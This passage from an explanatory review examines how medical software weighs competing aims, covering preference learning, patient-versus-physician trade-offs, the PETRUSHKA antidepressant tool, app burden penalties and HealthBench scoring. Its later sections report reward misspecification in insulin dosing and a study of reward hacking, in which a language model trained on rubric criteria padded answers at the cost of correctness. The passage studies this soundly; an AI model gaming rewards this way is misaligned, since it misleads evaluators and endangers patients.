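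On 200 new virtual patients, the learned policy ranked significantly better on survival than four fixed doses and random dosing. No random mixture of the fixed doses could match it on both toxicity and tumour size. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not compare it with a policy trained on the original rewards, so the experiment shows that a policy can be learned without those numerical rewards, but not that doing so leads to better treatment.

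The partial order removed the dispute about −60, but value judgements remain. Survival now has strict priority over toxicity, so no reduction in side effects can make up for a death. Because toxicity is measured at its peak, one terrible month counts the same as six. The learned policy also has to choose a dose for patients whose results the partial order cannot rank. That choice depends partly on the simulation, in which a unit of tumour size and a unit of toxicity raise the risk of death equally. Preferring survival therefore introduces an exchange rate between tumour size and toxicity that nobody had to state.

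Later work tries to learn the priorities themselves. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) fits an order of aims to comparisons between courses of treatment. In its cancer example, keeping the white blood cell count above a threshold comes before shrinking the tumour. When the simulated preferences instead followed a weighted sum, the method predicted them about as well as one that assumes a single score.

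### From comparisons back to a single score

Developers of language models also use comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the cancer simulation, the comparisons came from a fixed rule, not human judges.

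Reward models also usually turn the comparisons back into numbers. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives options A and B the scores R(A) and R(B):

probability that A is preferred to B = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A difference of 1 between the scores means that people prefer the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. All options are scored on one scale, so none is left unranked. Suppose 60% of people prefer a mild treatment that leaves a larger tumour, and 40% prefer a harsher one that leaves a smaller tumour. The mild treatment then scores 0.41 higher, so a policy that maximises the score will always choose it. Fürnkranz and colleagues' partial order would have left the two treatments unranked.

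### Learning rewards from hospital records

The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) presents inverse reinforcement learning, which can infer rewards from hospital records, as a remedy for poor proxy measures, such as a reward that encourages early discharge at the expense of safety. Another review, *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), warns that these records are incomplete, which raises the risk of learning from coincidental patterns. If a doctor withholds fluid because the patient looks swollen and nobody records the swelling, the software may infer that the doctor places little value on raising blood pressure.

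Researchers are still developing inverse reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with missing observations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. Simulators allow controlled tests but leave out much of what makes real prescribing hard to interpret.

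Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use hospital records without assuming that doctors' treatment decisions were close to the best possible. They argue that this assumption often fails because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary. Their method learns instead from the discharge summaries doctors later wrote for 25,370 intensive-care stays in Boston.

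A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. On a sample of 150 summaries, its scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another. The software then paired patients with different scores and used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward for each four-hour step of treatment. It gave more weight to pairs whose scores were further apart and whose summaries contained more information about sepsis care.

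The learned reward tracked several aims at once. It correlated slightly less strongly with death than a reward based on death alone did (−0.57 versus −0.64), but more strongly with days free of organ support (0.48 versus 0.38) and with the amount of vasopressors (−0.30 versus −0.15).

The five-point scale reintroduces the numbers that this approach was meant to avoid. It scores death after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline as 1, and death after a long or largely irreversible illness as 2. This order makes sense for judging whether better care could have saved the patient, but someone who wanted to spare patients suffering might give the long death the lowest score. The training formula also treats every one-point difference as equal, so moving from a prolonged death to survival with severe complications counts the same as moving from partial to good recovery.

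Tan and colleagues trained a treatment policy on this reward and checked whether patients did better when their doctors' decisions were closer to the policy's. The association with deaths was about as strong as for policies trained on standard rewards, but the associations with organ support, recovery from shock and the amount of treatment were stronger. The pattern held in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the associations were weaker.

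Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, not effects of the policy. Part of the advantage may also come from how the comparison was made. The policy recommends little treatment for less ill patients, so doctors who gave these patients high doses were far from the policy, and the analysis also counts those doses as treatment burden. The definitions of organ support and recovery from shock also depend on vasopressor use. The new policy had no advantage on deaths, which this overlap does not affect.

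## Whose trade-off: clinicians, patients and the public

Weights inferred from prescriptions or discharge summaries are mostly clinicians' weights. But patients live with the side effects and make the visits, and they may weigh them differently. Researchers can check by asking both groups to make the same trade-off.

### Strokes against bleeds

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Warfarin and aspirin lower the risk of stroke but can cause bleeding. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 63 physicians in Nova Scotia who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. For each drug, the researchers looked for the fewest prevented strokes that each participant thought would justify treatment and the most extra bleeds they would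 accept. The table gives the averages.

| Per 100 patients over two years | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 10.3 | 17.4 |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 6.7 | 14.7 |

Physicians and patients roughly agreed on how many strokes aspirin must prevent, and the small difference could be due to chance. The other three differences were statistically significant. If warfarin would prevent two strokes per 100 patients, software using the average physician's limit would advise against it, while software using the average patient's limit would recommend it.

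Neither group's average is a good guide to what one person would accept. The patients' limits for bleeding on warfarin had a standard deviation of 7.1, as large as the difference between the two groups' averages. If the answers were normally distributed, a randomly chosen physician would accept more bleeds than a randomly chosen patient about 22% of the time.

The kind of bleed also matters to patients. The 152 patients in *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as major bleeding outside the skull and 16 times as important as a less serious bleed. Software with a single entry for "bleeding" would treat the two kinds as equal.

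### Where the groups agree and differ

*Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 37 studies that asked doctors and patients the same questions. The table shows some of their answers.

| Question | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer: survival needed to justify chemotherapy, if it would be 3 years without | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
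| Endometrial cancer: extra five-year survival needed to add chemotherapy to radiotherapy | 5 points | 10 points |
| Low rectal cancer: highest risk of regrowth accepted to avoid surgery | 5% | 20% |
| Breast cancer: share who would find six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one more month of life | 18% | 42% |
| Breast cancer: the same, for 24 more months | 97% | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that patients put more weight on health benefits and physicians put more on side effects. The evidence on health benefits is thin. Patients ranked 11 of them higher than physicians did, out of 20 that the two groups ranked differently in choice experiments. The split was clearer for side effects, with physicians ranking 25 of 38 higher.

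Patients also ranked 11 of 16 features of the treatment process higher, such as how and how often they would receive a drug. An earlier review across all of medicine by Harrison and colleagues likewise found that patients cared more about process, but it found that professionals cared more about outcomes. Only four of its 44 studies showed clear agreement between the groups. Process includes infusions, monitoring and waiting, so weights taken only from clinicians probably undervalue patient burden.

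Patients can also differ more from one another than doctors do. In one study in the review, physicians and patients said what survival gain would justify five years on an aromatase inhibitor, a hormone-lowering drug for breast cancer. About 83% of physicians wanted a gain of 1% to 5%, but only 26% of patients did. Another 30% of patients would take the drug for a gain of less than 1%, and 17% wanted more than 20%, so the average patient's trade-off would suit few of these women.

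A newer study by Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, asked 1,784 Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes and 168 physicians to choose between hypothetical drugs. Patients cared most about what they would pay, while physicians cared most about the risk of low blood glucose, followed by heart protection. Physicians thought it reasonable for patients to pay 864 yuan (about $121) a month for heart protection, but patients were willing to pay 277. The published coefficients imply only about 210 yuan for patients, which would make the gap wider.

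The largest group of patients (31%) chose mainly on cost, and rural patients were more likely to belong to it. Xiang and colleagues found no directly corresponding group among physicians.

Chevance, Tomlinson and colleagues (2022), in *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses*, asked 1,631 patients and 281 health professionals to rank 30 side effects of antidepressants. Patients ranked insomnia, anxiety and fatigue highest, while professionals ranked sexual dysfunction, weight gain and erectile problems highest, though both groups' top six included weight gain, agitation and sexual dysfunction. Apart from insomnia, no side effect was among the three most troublesome for more than a quarter of patients, so a doctor who knew the patients' average ranking would still have to ask each patient which side effects matter most to them.

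### Estimating one patient's weights

A questionnaire can supply the weights for a treatment rule. Butler, Laber, Davis and Kosorok (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, first estimate the best treatment for every weighting of two outcomes, much as Lizotte and colleagues did. They then estimate the patient's own weighting from the questionnaire, treating each answer as imperfect evidence. For this they use item response theory, which examiners use to infer a student's ability from test answers.

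In an invented example, a patient divides a total weight of 1 between symptom relief and avoiding weight gain. The weight on symptom relief is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A questionnaire has three statements like "I would put up with weight gain to be free of my symptoms". Patients who put a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 on symptom relief agree with each statement 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, respectively.

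| Statements the patient has agreed with | Chance the weight is 0.25 (%) | Chance it is 0.5 (%) | Chance it is 0.75 (%) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None asked yet | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0.50 |
| One | 13 | 33 | 53 | 0.60 |
| Two | 4 | 27 | 69 | 0.66 |
| Three | 1 | 19 | 79 | 0.70 |

For the earlier drugs X and Y, the advice changes when the weight on symptom relief passes two-thirds. The rule would therefore recommend Y, which causes less weight gain, until the third answer and then switch to X. Software could stop asking questions once no further answer could change the recommended treatment.

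Butler and colleagues prove that with enough patients and questions, their rule approaches the one they would get if they knew each patient's preferences. They illustrate the rule with data from the CATIE schizophrenia trial. The proof assumes that the questions measure the trade-off at stake, but a patient might agree that symptoms matter more than weight without having a gain of 15 kilograms in mind.

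Patients also have to be willing to answer. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025) had 123 people in Germany try five methods of stating their treatment preferences for an imaginary progressive disease. One was PAPRIKA, in which people repeatedly choose between two treatments that differ on two features. The others were the standard gamble, the time trade-off, dividing 100 points among the features, and picking the most and least important features from small sets.

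Respondents rated PAPRIKA best for letting them express which treatment they preferred, at 4.0 out of 5. The standard gamble scored 3.6 and the time trade-off 3.5. Dividing points and picking from sets seemed the least complicated but scored only 3.3 and 3.1. About 88% of respondents had a university degree or had qualified for university, so other patients might find PAPRIKA harder. The ratings measure how much people liked a method and don't establish whether its weights would lead to a treatment the patient is later glad to have chosen.

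### How PETRUSHKA ranks antidepressants

PETRUSHKA is a web tool from the University of Oxford that doctors and patients use together to choose an antidepressant. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. One model, trained on the records of 187,757 patients in England, predicts how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine. Another uses data from 130 trials to predict how much better or worse that patient would do on each of 15 other drugs. The tool adds the two predictions. It uses a similar method to estimate the chance that the patient will stop taking each drug and the risk of each of 30 side effects.

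The tool then gives each drug a score from 0 to 1. Efficacy, staying on the drug and avoiding side effects each have a weight of one-third. Patients can say which side effects they most want to avoid, and their answers determine how the weight for side effects is divided among them. The table shows this for three invented drugs and two patients, one who worries only about weight gain and one who worries only about insomnia.

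| Drug | Efficacy | Staying on the drug | Avoiding weight gain | Avoiding insomnia | Score, first patient | Score, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.53 | **0.77** |
| L | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.70** | 0.57 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Doctors can exclude drugs that don't suit the patient's medical history. The tool then shows the three highest-scoring drugs. For each one, it shows the strength of the recommendation as up to five dots, along with the predicted risks of the side effects the patient selected. It shows a drug's name only after the doctor and patient have chosen it.

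The fixed weights of one third limit which preferences a patient can express. A patient might dislike weight gain more than any other side effect but care far more about recovery than about side effects. With a weight of 0.8 on efficacy and 0.1 on each of the other two aims, drug K would score 0.72 and drug L 0.63. PETRUSHKA would still rank K last for this patient, because it doesn't allow weight to be moved from side effects to efficacy. The developers also treat the three aims as independent, but side effects are a common reason for stopping a drug, so the score partly counts them twice.

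The patient's answers may account for much of the difference between two people's lists. For side effects and for stopping treatment, Ostinelli and colleagues took the ratios between drugs from pooled trial results and applied the same ratios to everyone. Two patients can therefore see different risks of weight gain, but the drugs stay in the same order of risk. Only the efficacy model can change the order of the drugs on a single aim based on the patient's characteristics.

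The list of side effects is incomplete too. Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that it omits emotional blunting, which was the most common answer when Chevance and colleagues asked people what was missing from their own list.

### What the trial found

A randomised trial published in JAMA in 2026 compared PETRUSHKA with usual care at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The investigators randomised 540 adults with major depression, of whom 520 proved eligible, and included 493 in the main analysis. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the antidepressant first prescribed, compared with 27% in usual care. In the PETRUSHKA group, 9% had stopped because of side effects, compared with 16% in usual care.

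In the trial, 83% of patients continued in one group and 73% in the other, so patients in the first group were about 14% more likely to continue and about 40% less likely to stop. The trial's lay summary, *End of Trial Report* (2026), wrongly describes them as "around 40% more likely to continue".

Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average score on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire was 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, an adjusted difference of 1.9 points. But only 129 patients in each group supplied this score, about half of those eligible. The advantage would disappear if, among the patients without scores, those in the PETRUSHKA group did about two points worse than those in usual care.

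Patients and doctors also knew who was using the tool. Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, explain that blinding was impossible because both enter their preferences. This matters for the main result, whether patients continued treatment, because someone who has just helped to choose a drug may give it longer, whatever its effects. Continuation also makes up a third of the tool's score, so the trial tested the tool partly on the quantity it was built to improve.

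According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), the benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% stopped treatment with PETRUSHKA and 28% with usual care, but not among patients of psychiatrists. In an accompanying editorial, Gregory Simon suggests that psychiatrists' greater experience leaves less room for improvement, but the numbers are too small to tell. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves 33 people. Five of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and three of 18 with usual care.

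The trial cannot show why more patients continued their antidepressant. The predictions may have led to better drug choices, the preference questions may have steered people away from side effects they would not tolerate, or the conversation may have made them more committed. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani, who led the trial, accepts that its design cannot separate better matching from shared decision-making, and says that doing so would take a much larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial one.

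A factorial trial could assign patients to receive predictions alone, preference questions alone, both, or neither. If every group had a conversation of the same length, comparing the groups would measure the separate effects of the predictions and the questions.

The most frequent choices with PETRUSHKA were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, whereas doctors in usual care most often prescribed sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Patients may also have continued simply because the first three drugs suited more people. If so, a fixed recommendation to start with one of them might have worked as well. A group of patients whose doctors followed that recommendation would test this.

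Clinics may care less about what causes the tool's results than about the results themselves. The tool takes three minutes to use, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, though its cost-effectiveness and long-term results are still unknown. The cause matters more to developers, who have to decide whether to spend money on better predictions or better questions.

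### Who should decide

The case for using the patient's trade-off begins with the fact that the patient bears the consequences. Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argue in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) that choosing a treatment requires an accurate "preference diagnosis" as well as a medical one. Doctors can badly misjudge what patients want. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors often misdiagnose patient treatment preferences* reports their example of physicians who believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would put keeping the breast first, when 7% did. But Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues found in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* (2013) that German HIV physicians' judgements were close to what patients wanted.

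Patients' first answers may also be poorly informed. In another of Mulley and colleagues' examples, 40% fewer patients with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they knew about the risk of sexual dysfunction. Zhang and colleagues note that people who have come through a treatment tend to favour it, so a survey of former patients may overstate its appeal to new ones. Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* that some patients would rather leave the decision to their doctor. These are good reasons to inform patients before asking them, and to let them decline to answer. The case for using the doctor's own trade-off instead is weaker, because doctors disagree with one another and the wording of a question affects them too.

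A patient's preference cannot settle a trade-off that also affects other people. Suppose a clinic has room for 200 follow-up visits per 1,000 patients and lets each patient choose how sensitive their alert is. If half choose a setting that sends 30% of them for follow-up, and the rest choose one that sends 20%, the clinic needs 250 visits. Fifty people have to wait, and the patients' preferences about their own care do not determine which fifty.

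People may choose differently for themselves than for a shared budget. In a small German study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 56% of melanoma patients preferred 16 weeks of life with the drug ipilimumab to eight weeks with chemotherapy and milder side effects. When the researchers asked how to spend €100,000, only 4% chose ipilimumab, while 46% chose skin screening and 46% chose prevention. Among physicians, 83% preferred ipilimumab to chemotherapy, but only 3% would have spent the money on it. The percentages are rough because each group had only 30 people, but the difference between the two sets of answers is large.

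Fairness between groups raises a similar difficulty, because no single patient experiences a gap in sensitivity. Following each patient's wishes can even widen the gaps between groups. If rural patients with diabetes choose cheaper drugs because they cannot afford the ones that protect the heart, a tool that applies their trade-offs will leave them less protected than richer patients. An insurer or a government could help by lowering the price, but asking patients better questions about their preferences would not.

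It therefore makes sense to divide the decision. A public body, advised by patients and clinicians, can set the constraints (fairness requirements and limits on shared resources), as OPTN tried to do for lungs by consulting the wider transplant community. Clinicians can rule out unsafe options, and the patient's weights can then determine the choice among the rest.

It will not always be clear whether a trade-off belongs to the patient or the public. An extra scan takes up the patient's afternoon and also a place in the queue that another patient could use. A public body could handle this by publishing a figure for how much a scan affects other patients' care, so that the software can add it to the burden on the patient.

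### Patient preferences as evidence for regulators

Regulators use patient preference data to judge products for whole groups of patients. On 30 March 2026, the FDA announced the final version of its medical device guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026). It replaces a 2016 version and makes only minor changes to a 2024 draft, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices*. Companies do not have to submit preference data, which the agency considers most useful for devices where patients' choices depend on personal preferences.

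The 2016 version of the FDA's patient preference guidance covered only a few kinds of application, such as premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. According to Medmarc's *FDA Updates Patient Preference Guidance*, the new version also covers 510(k) applications, for devices similar to those already on the market, and the breakthrough devices programme. For drugs, the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026), prepared under an international council that harmonises drug regulation.

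If a preference study shows that enough patients would accept a product's risks, a regulator may approve it even though the average patient would refuse it. If the patients studied by Devereaux and colleagues had been considering a new drug that caused 15 extra bleeds per 100 people, the average patient would have accepted it, but the average physician would not have. Approval would make the drug available both to patients who would accept that risk and to those who would not, and a doctor would still have to find out whether each patient would accept it.

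## Trade-offs in systems that act without a clinician

Some health software acts without a doctor checking each decision, unlike a ranked list of drugs, which a doctor can overrule. The most established example is automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, although most users still enter their meals. Phone apps decide when to prompt people to walk or brush their teeth. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The software can then renew prescriptions itself and pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

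The renewal software needs a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful, and this rule determines how many unnecessary consultations patients have for each unsafe renewal it prevents. If the rule is badly chosen, a doctor who reads every recommendation may reject the bad advice, but software that acts alone applies the rule to everyone until somebody examines the overall results. A pump that adjusts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to check individually.

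Aims missing from the software also matter more when it acts without a clinician. In the antidepressant study with sliders, doctors could remember that venlafaxine can raise blood pressure even though the software had no slider for it. Software acting alone would not have accounted for the risk.

### A penalty for too many prompts

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. Twice a day, an hour before the user's normal brushing time, its algorithm decides whether to send a message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed a reward function that includes a cost for sending too many. An electronic toothbrush records how long the user brushes and for how much of that time they press too hard:

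quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

reward = quality − penalty

The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which learns which action brings the best immediate reward in each situation. It runs reliably on little data but does not model how today's message affects the user's response to next week's. The penalty stands in for that delayed effect. It applies only when the app sends a message, and has two parts:

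- 100 points if the user has recently brushed well and received messages at more than about half of the decision times
- 100 points if the user has received messages at more than about 80% of them, however well they brush

"Recently" means the last 14 decision times (one week), with the latest counting about 2.6 times as much as the earliest. Brushing well means an average quality above 111 seconds.

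| Recent brushing quality | Recent decision times with a message | Penalty for another message |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60% | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 60% | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 90% | 100 |
| 120 seconds | 90% | 200 |

The penalty for one message too many therefore equals the value of 100 seconds of good brushing, most of the two minutes that dentists recommend. In the last row, the penalty exceeds the highest possible quality score, so no improvement in that brushing session could justify the message.

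Trella and colleagues used simulations to choose the size of the penalties. They modelled brushing on records from 13 people, none of whom had received messages, so they had to assume how people would respond to them. Simulated users who received too many messages responded less to later ones, but became responsive again if the messages became less frequent. The team tested different penalties in simulated trials of 72 users over 70 days, under three assumptions about how much responsiveness would fall.

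Brushing was worst in every comparison when there was no penalty. The best penalties depended on the assumed loss of responsiveness and on whether the team judged them by the average user or the user at the 25th percentile. As a compromise, the team provisionally set both penalties at 100.

This result comes partly from how the simulation was designed. Simulated users lost interest at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty, so the penalty gave the algorithm a well-timed signal. Real users may tire of messages sooner, later or for other reasons.

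The team also judged each penalty only by how well people brushed, so a message that annoyed someone without affecting their brushing counted as harmless. The penalty therefore protects brushing from the effects of burden but gives patient burden no weight of its own. To weigh burden separately, the team would have to ask users how much brushing quality they would give up to receive fewer messages.

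The team has since run the algorithm in a clinical trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the design choices this required, and the team planned a randomised second phase for 2025. Running the algorithm successfully does not show that the messages improved brushing or that the penalty made them less annoying. The evidence for the penalty still comes from the simulations, and testing its effect on users would require comparing users of the same app with and without it.

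### How HeartSteps keeps track of burden

HeartSteps is an app that can suggest physical activity at five times each day. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) tracks burden with a running total called the dosage:

new dosage = λ × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision time

λ is between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly the dosage fades. If λ is 0.9, the dosage for a user who gets a suggestion every time approaches 10, then falls to about 5.9 after a day without any. The dosage also counts messages that ask people to move after sitting for a long time, because these can be a burden too.

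Oralytics subtracts a penalty that its designers chose. HeartSteps instead uses the dosage to estimate how much a suggestion now will reduce the benefit of later ones, starting with data from an earlier study. The penalty for interrupting someone can then depend on evidence about how people respond. But, as Trella and colleagues point out, the HeartSteps estimate depends only on how many messages a person has received, while the Oralytics penalty also depends on how well they are doing.

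Both methods infer burden from its effect on behaviour, so neither accounts for people who dislike the messages but keep walking or brushing. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) says the HeartSteps reward could include how people feel about physical activity as well as their step counts. Learning this usually means asking them, which is another interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses when to take a measurement. In simulations based on 42 HeartSteps participants, the best strategy was to measure selectively or never, depending on the assumptions.

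### When better optimisation makes things worse

A badly chosen reward would lead to annoying messages in Oralytics, but it could lead to a dangerous dose in an insulin-dosing system. The invented example below uses a proxy reward that counts only hours of high glucose, although an hour of low glucose is five times as harmful.

| Dosing | Hours high per day | Hours low per day | Penalty under the proxy | True harm |
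|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | **6** |
| Aggressive | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Very aggressive | 2 | 3 | **2** | 17 |

A weak algorithm might move from cautious to moderate dosing, which reduces both the proxy penalty and the true harm, so its designers would conclude that the reward works. A stronger algorithm with the same reward would find the very aggressive policy, which causes nearly three times the harm.

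Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulated tasks that included insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They varied the size of the algorithm's neural network, how long it trained, how finely it adjusted its actions and how accurately it observed the situation. More capable algorithms often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true objective. In some tasks, behaviour changed abruptly once the algorithm passed a certain capability level, so tests of a weaker version would not have revealed the change.

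The glucose task involved both the health risk from a patient's glucose levels and the cost of treatment. The error was to reward a proxy instead of the quantity that mattered, rather than to set a weight slightly too high or too low. As an algorithm gets better at maximising such a proxy, whatever the proxy leaves out can get worse.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later explained why a proxy can look sound before an algorithm optimises it. The proxy may correlate well with the true objective while a trusted policy makes the decisions, then lose that correlation under optimisation. They propose penalising the algorithm for entering situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches. This reduced the problem in several simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, but it also keeps the algorithm close to existing practice, which limits improvements as well as harm.

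### Insulin doses with a physician's veto

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar safeguard in a system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained the system on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One model predicted how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin, and a second learned to choose doses by practising on those predictions. Training rewarded the second model for good glucose readings and penalised it for departing from the doses that clinicians had chosen.

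The reward for each reading follows a standard risk formula. The values below assume the formula's brackets are in their usual place, which differs from the printed version.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Glucose (mmol/L) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Below 3.9 | −1 |
| 70 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 112 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 180 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 219 or more | 12.1 or more | −1 |

This reward treats a mild low of 65 mg/dL as just as bad as a dangerous low of 40 or a high of 220. The Glycemia Risk Index gives more weight to very low readings than to mildly low ones. Staying close to clinicians' doses may partly correct for this flaw in the reward, because clinicians know that 40 is worse than 65. The reward also omits the burden of injections and finger-prick tests.

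The system's doses differed from those chosen by an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 0.95 units for senior physicians and 1.46 for junior ones. Wang and colleagues then used the system to treat 16 patients for up to five days. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range hardly changed (from 1.2% to 1.3%), and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

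The trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software. The patients ate standard hospital meals and had their insulin adjusted daily, which would probably have helped them even without the software. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that clinicians' own adjustments would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall they observed with the system.

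A physician also confirmed the system's doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of its recommendations, so the trial's safety results describe the software and the physicians together. Nobody knows what would have happened if patients had received the roughly one in ten recommended doses that physicians rejected. A randomised trial from the same hospital, published in 2025, found AI-assisted insulin dosing no worse than physicians' dosing for time in the target range. That supports using the software as an assistant, but the trial did not test it without supervision.

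### How HealthBench weighs medical advice

People also ask chatbots for medical advice with no clinician present. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well language models respond in such conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, worth up to 10 points for something a good answer should do and down to −10 for something it should not do. Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how the points combine:

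score for a conversation = total points of all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

HealthBench's overall score is the average over conversations, each counted equally. The benchmark therefore weights clinical aims using thousands of separate sets of weights.

Suppose a person asks about a two-day headache with no warning signs. In this invented set of criteria, an answer earns 8 points for listing warning signs, 5 for suggesting a suitable painkiller, 4 for asking about other medicines and 3 for explaining when to see a doctor. It loses 6 points for recommending a brain scan. A short answer that meets every positive criterion except asking about other medicines, and doesn't recommend a scan, scores 16/20, or 80%. A longer answer that meets all four but also recommends a scan scores 14/20, or 70%.

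If the doctors had not thought to include the scan, the longer answer would have scored 100%. An unnecessary test reduces a HealthBench score only if someone anticipated it, and the size of the reduction depends on the other criteria. The scan lowers the score by 30 percentage points here, but would lower it by only 12 in a conversation with 50 positive points available.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 76.1% of HealthBench's weight rewards answers for including something, while only 22.5% depends on being correct or leaving something out. They also trained a small language model on medical questions, rewarding it by similar criteria, and 90.2% of the weight in that training set was for including something.

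After training with a reliable grader, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions. Without the criteria, the same judges preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once. Still, the result resembles the glucose example, because training improved what the reward counted and worsened what it mostly left out.

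*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that HealthBench distinguished better between answers as the number of criteria rose, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

OpenAI now recommends comparing its strongest models on HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench that covers tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot. Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. A longer one loses 1.47 points for every 500 extra characters on HealthBench Professional, or 2.99 on the original HealthBench, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

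| Model | HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted | Original HealthBench, unadjusted | Original HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | **58.4** | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | **68.2** | **64.7** | 56.9 | **58.3** |

These are the corrected figures from September 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the other two models and gave shorter answers on average, so choosing it over them involves no trade-off between score and length. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 ranks higher than GPT-6 Astra if the length penalty is less than about 1.4 points per 500 characters, and lower if the penalty is larger.

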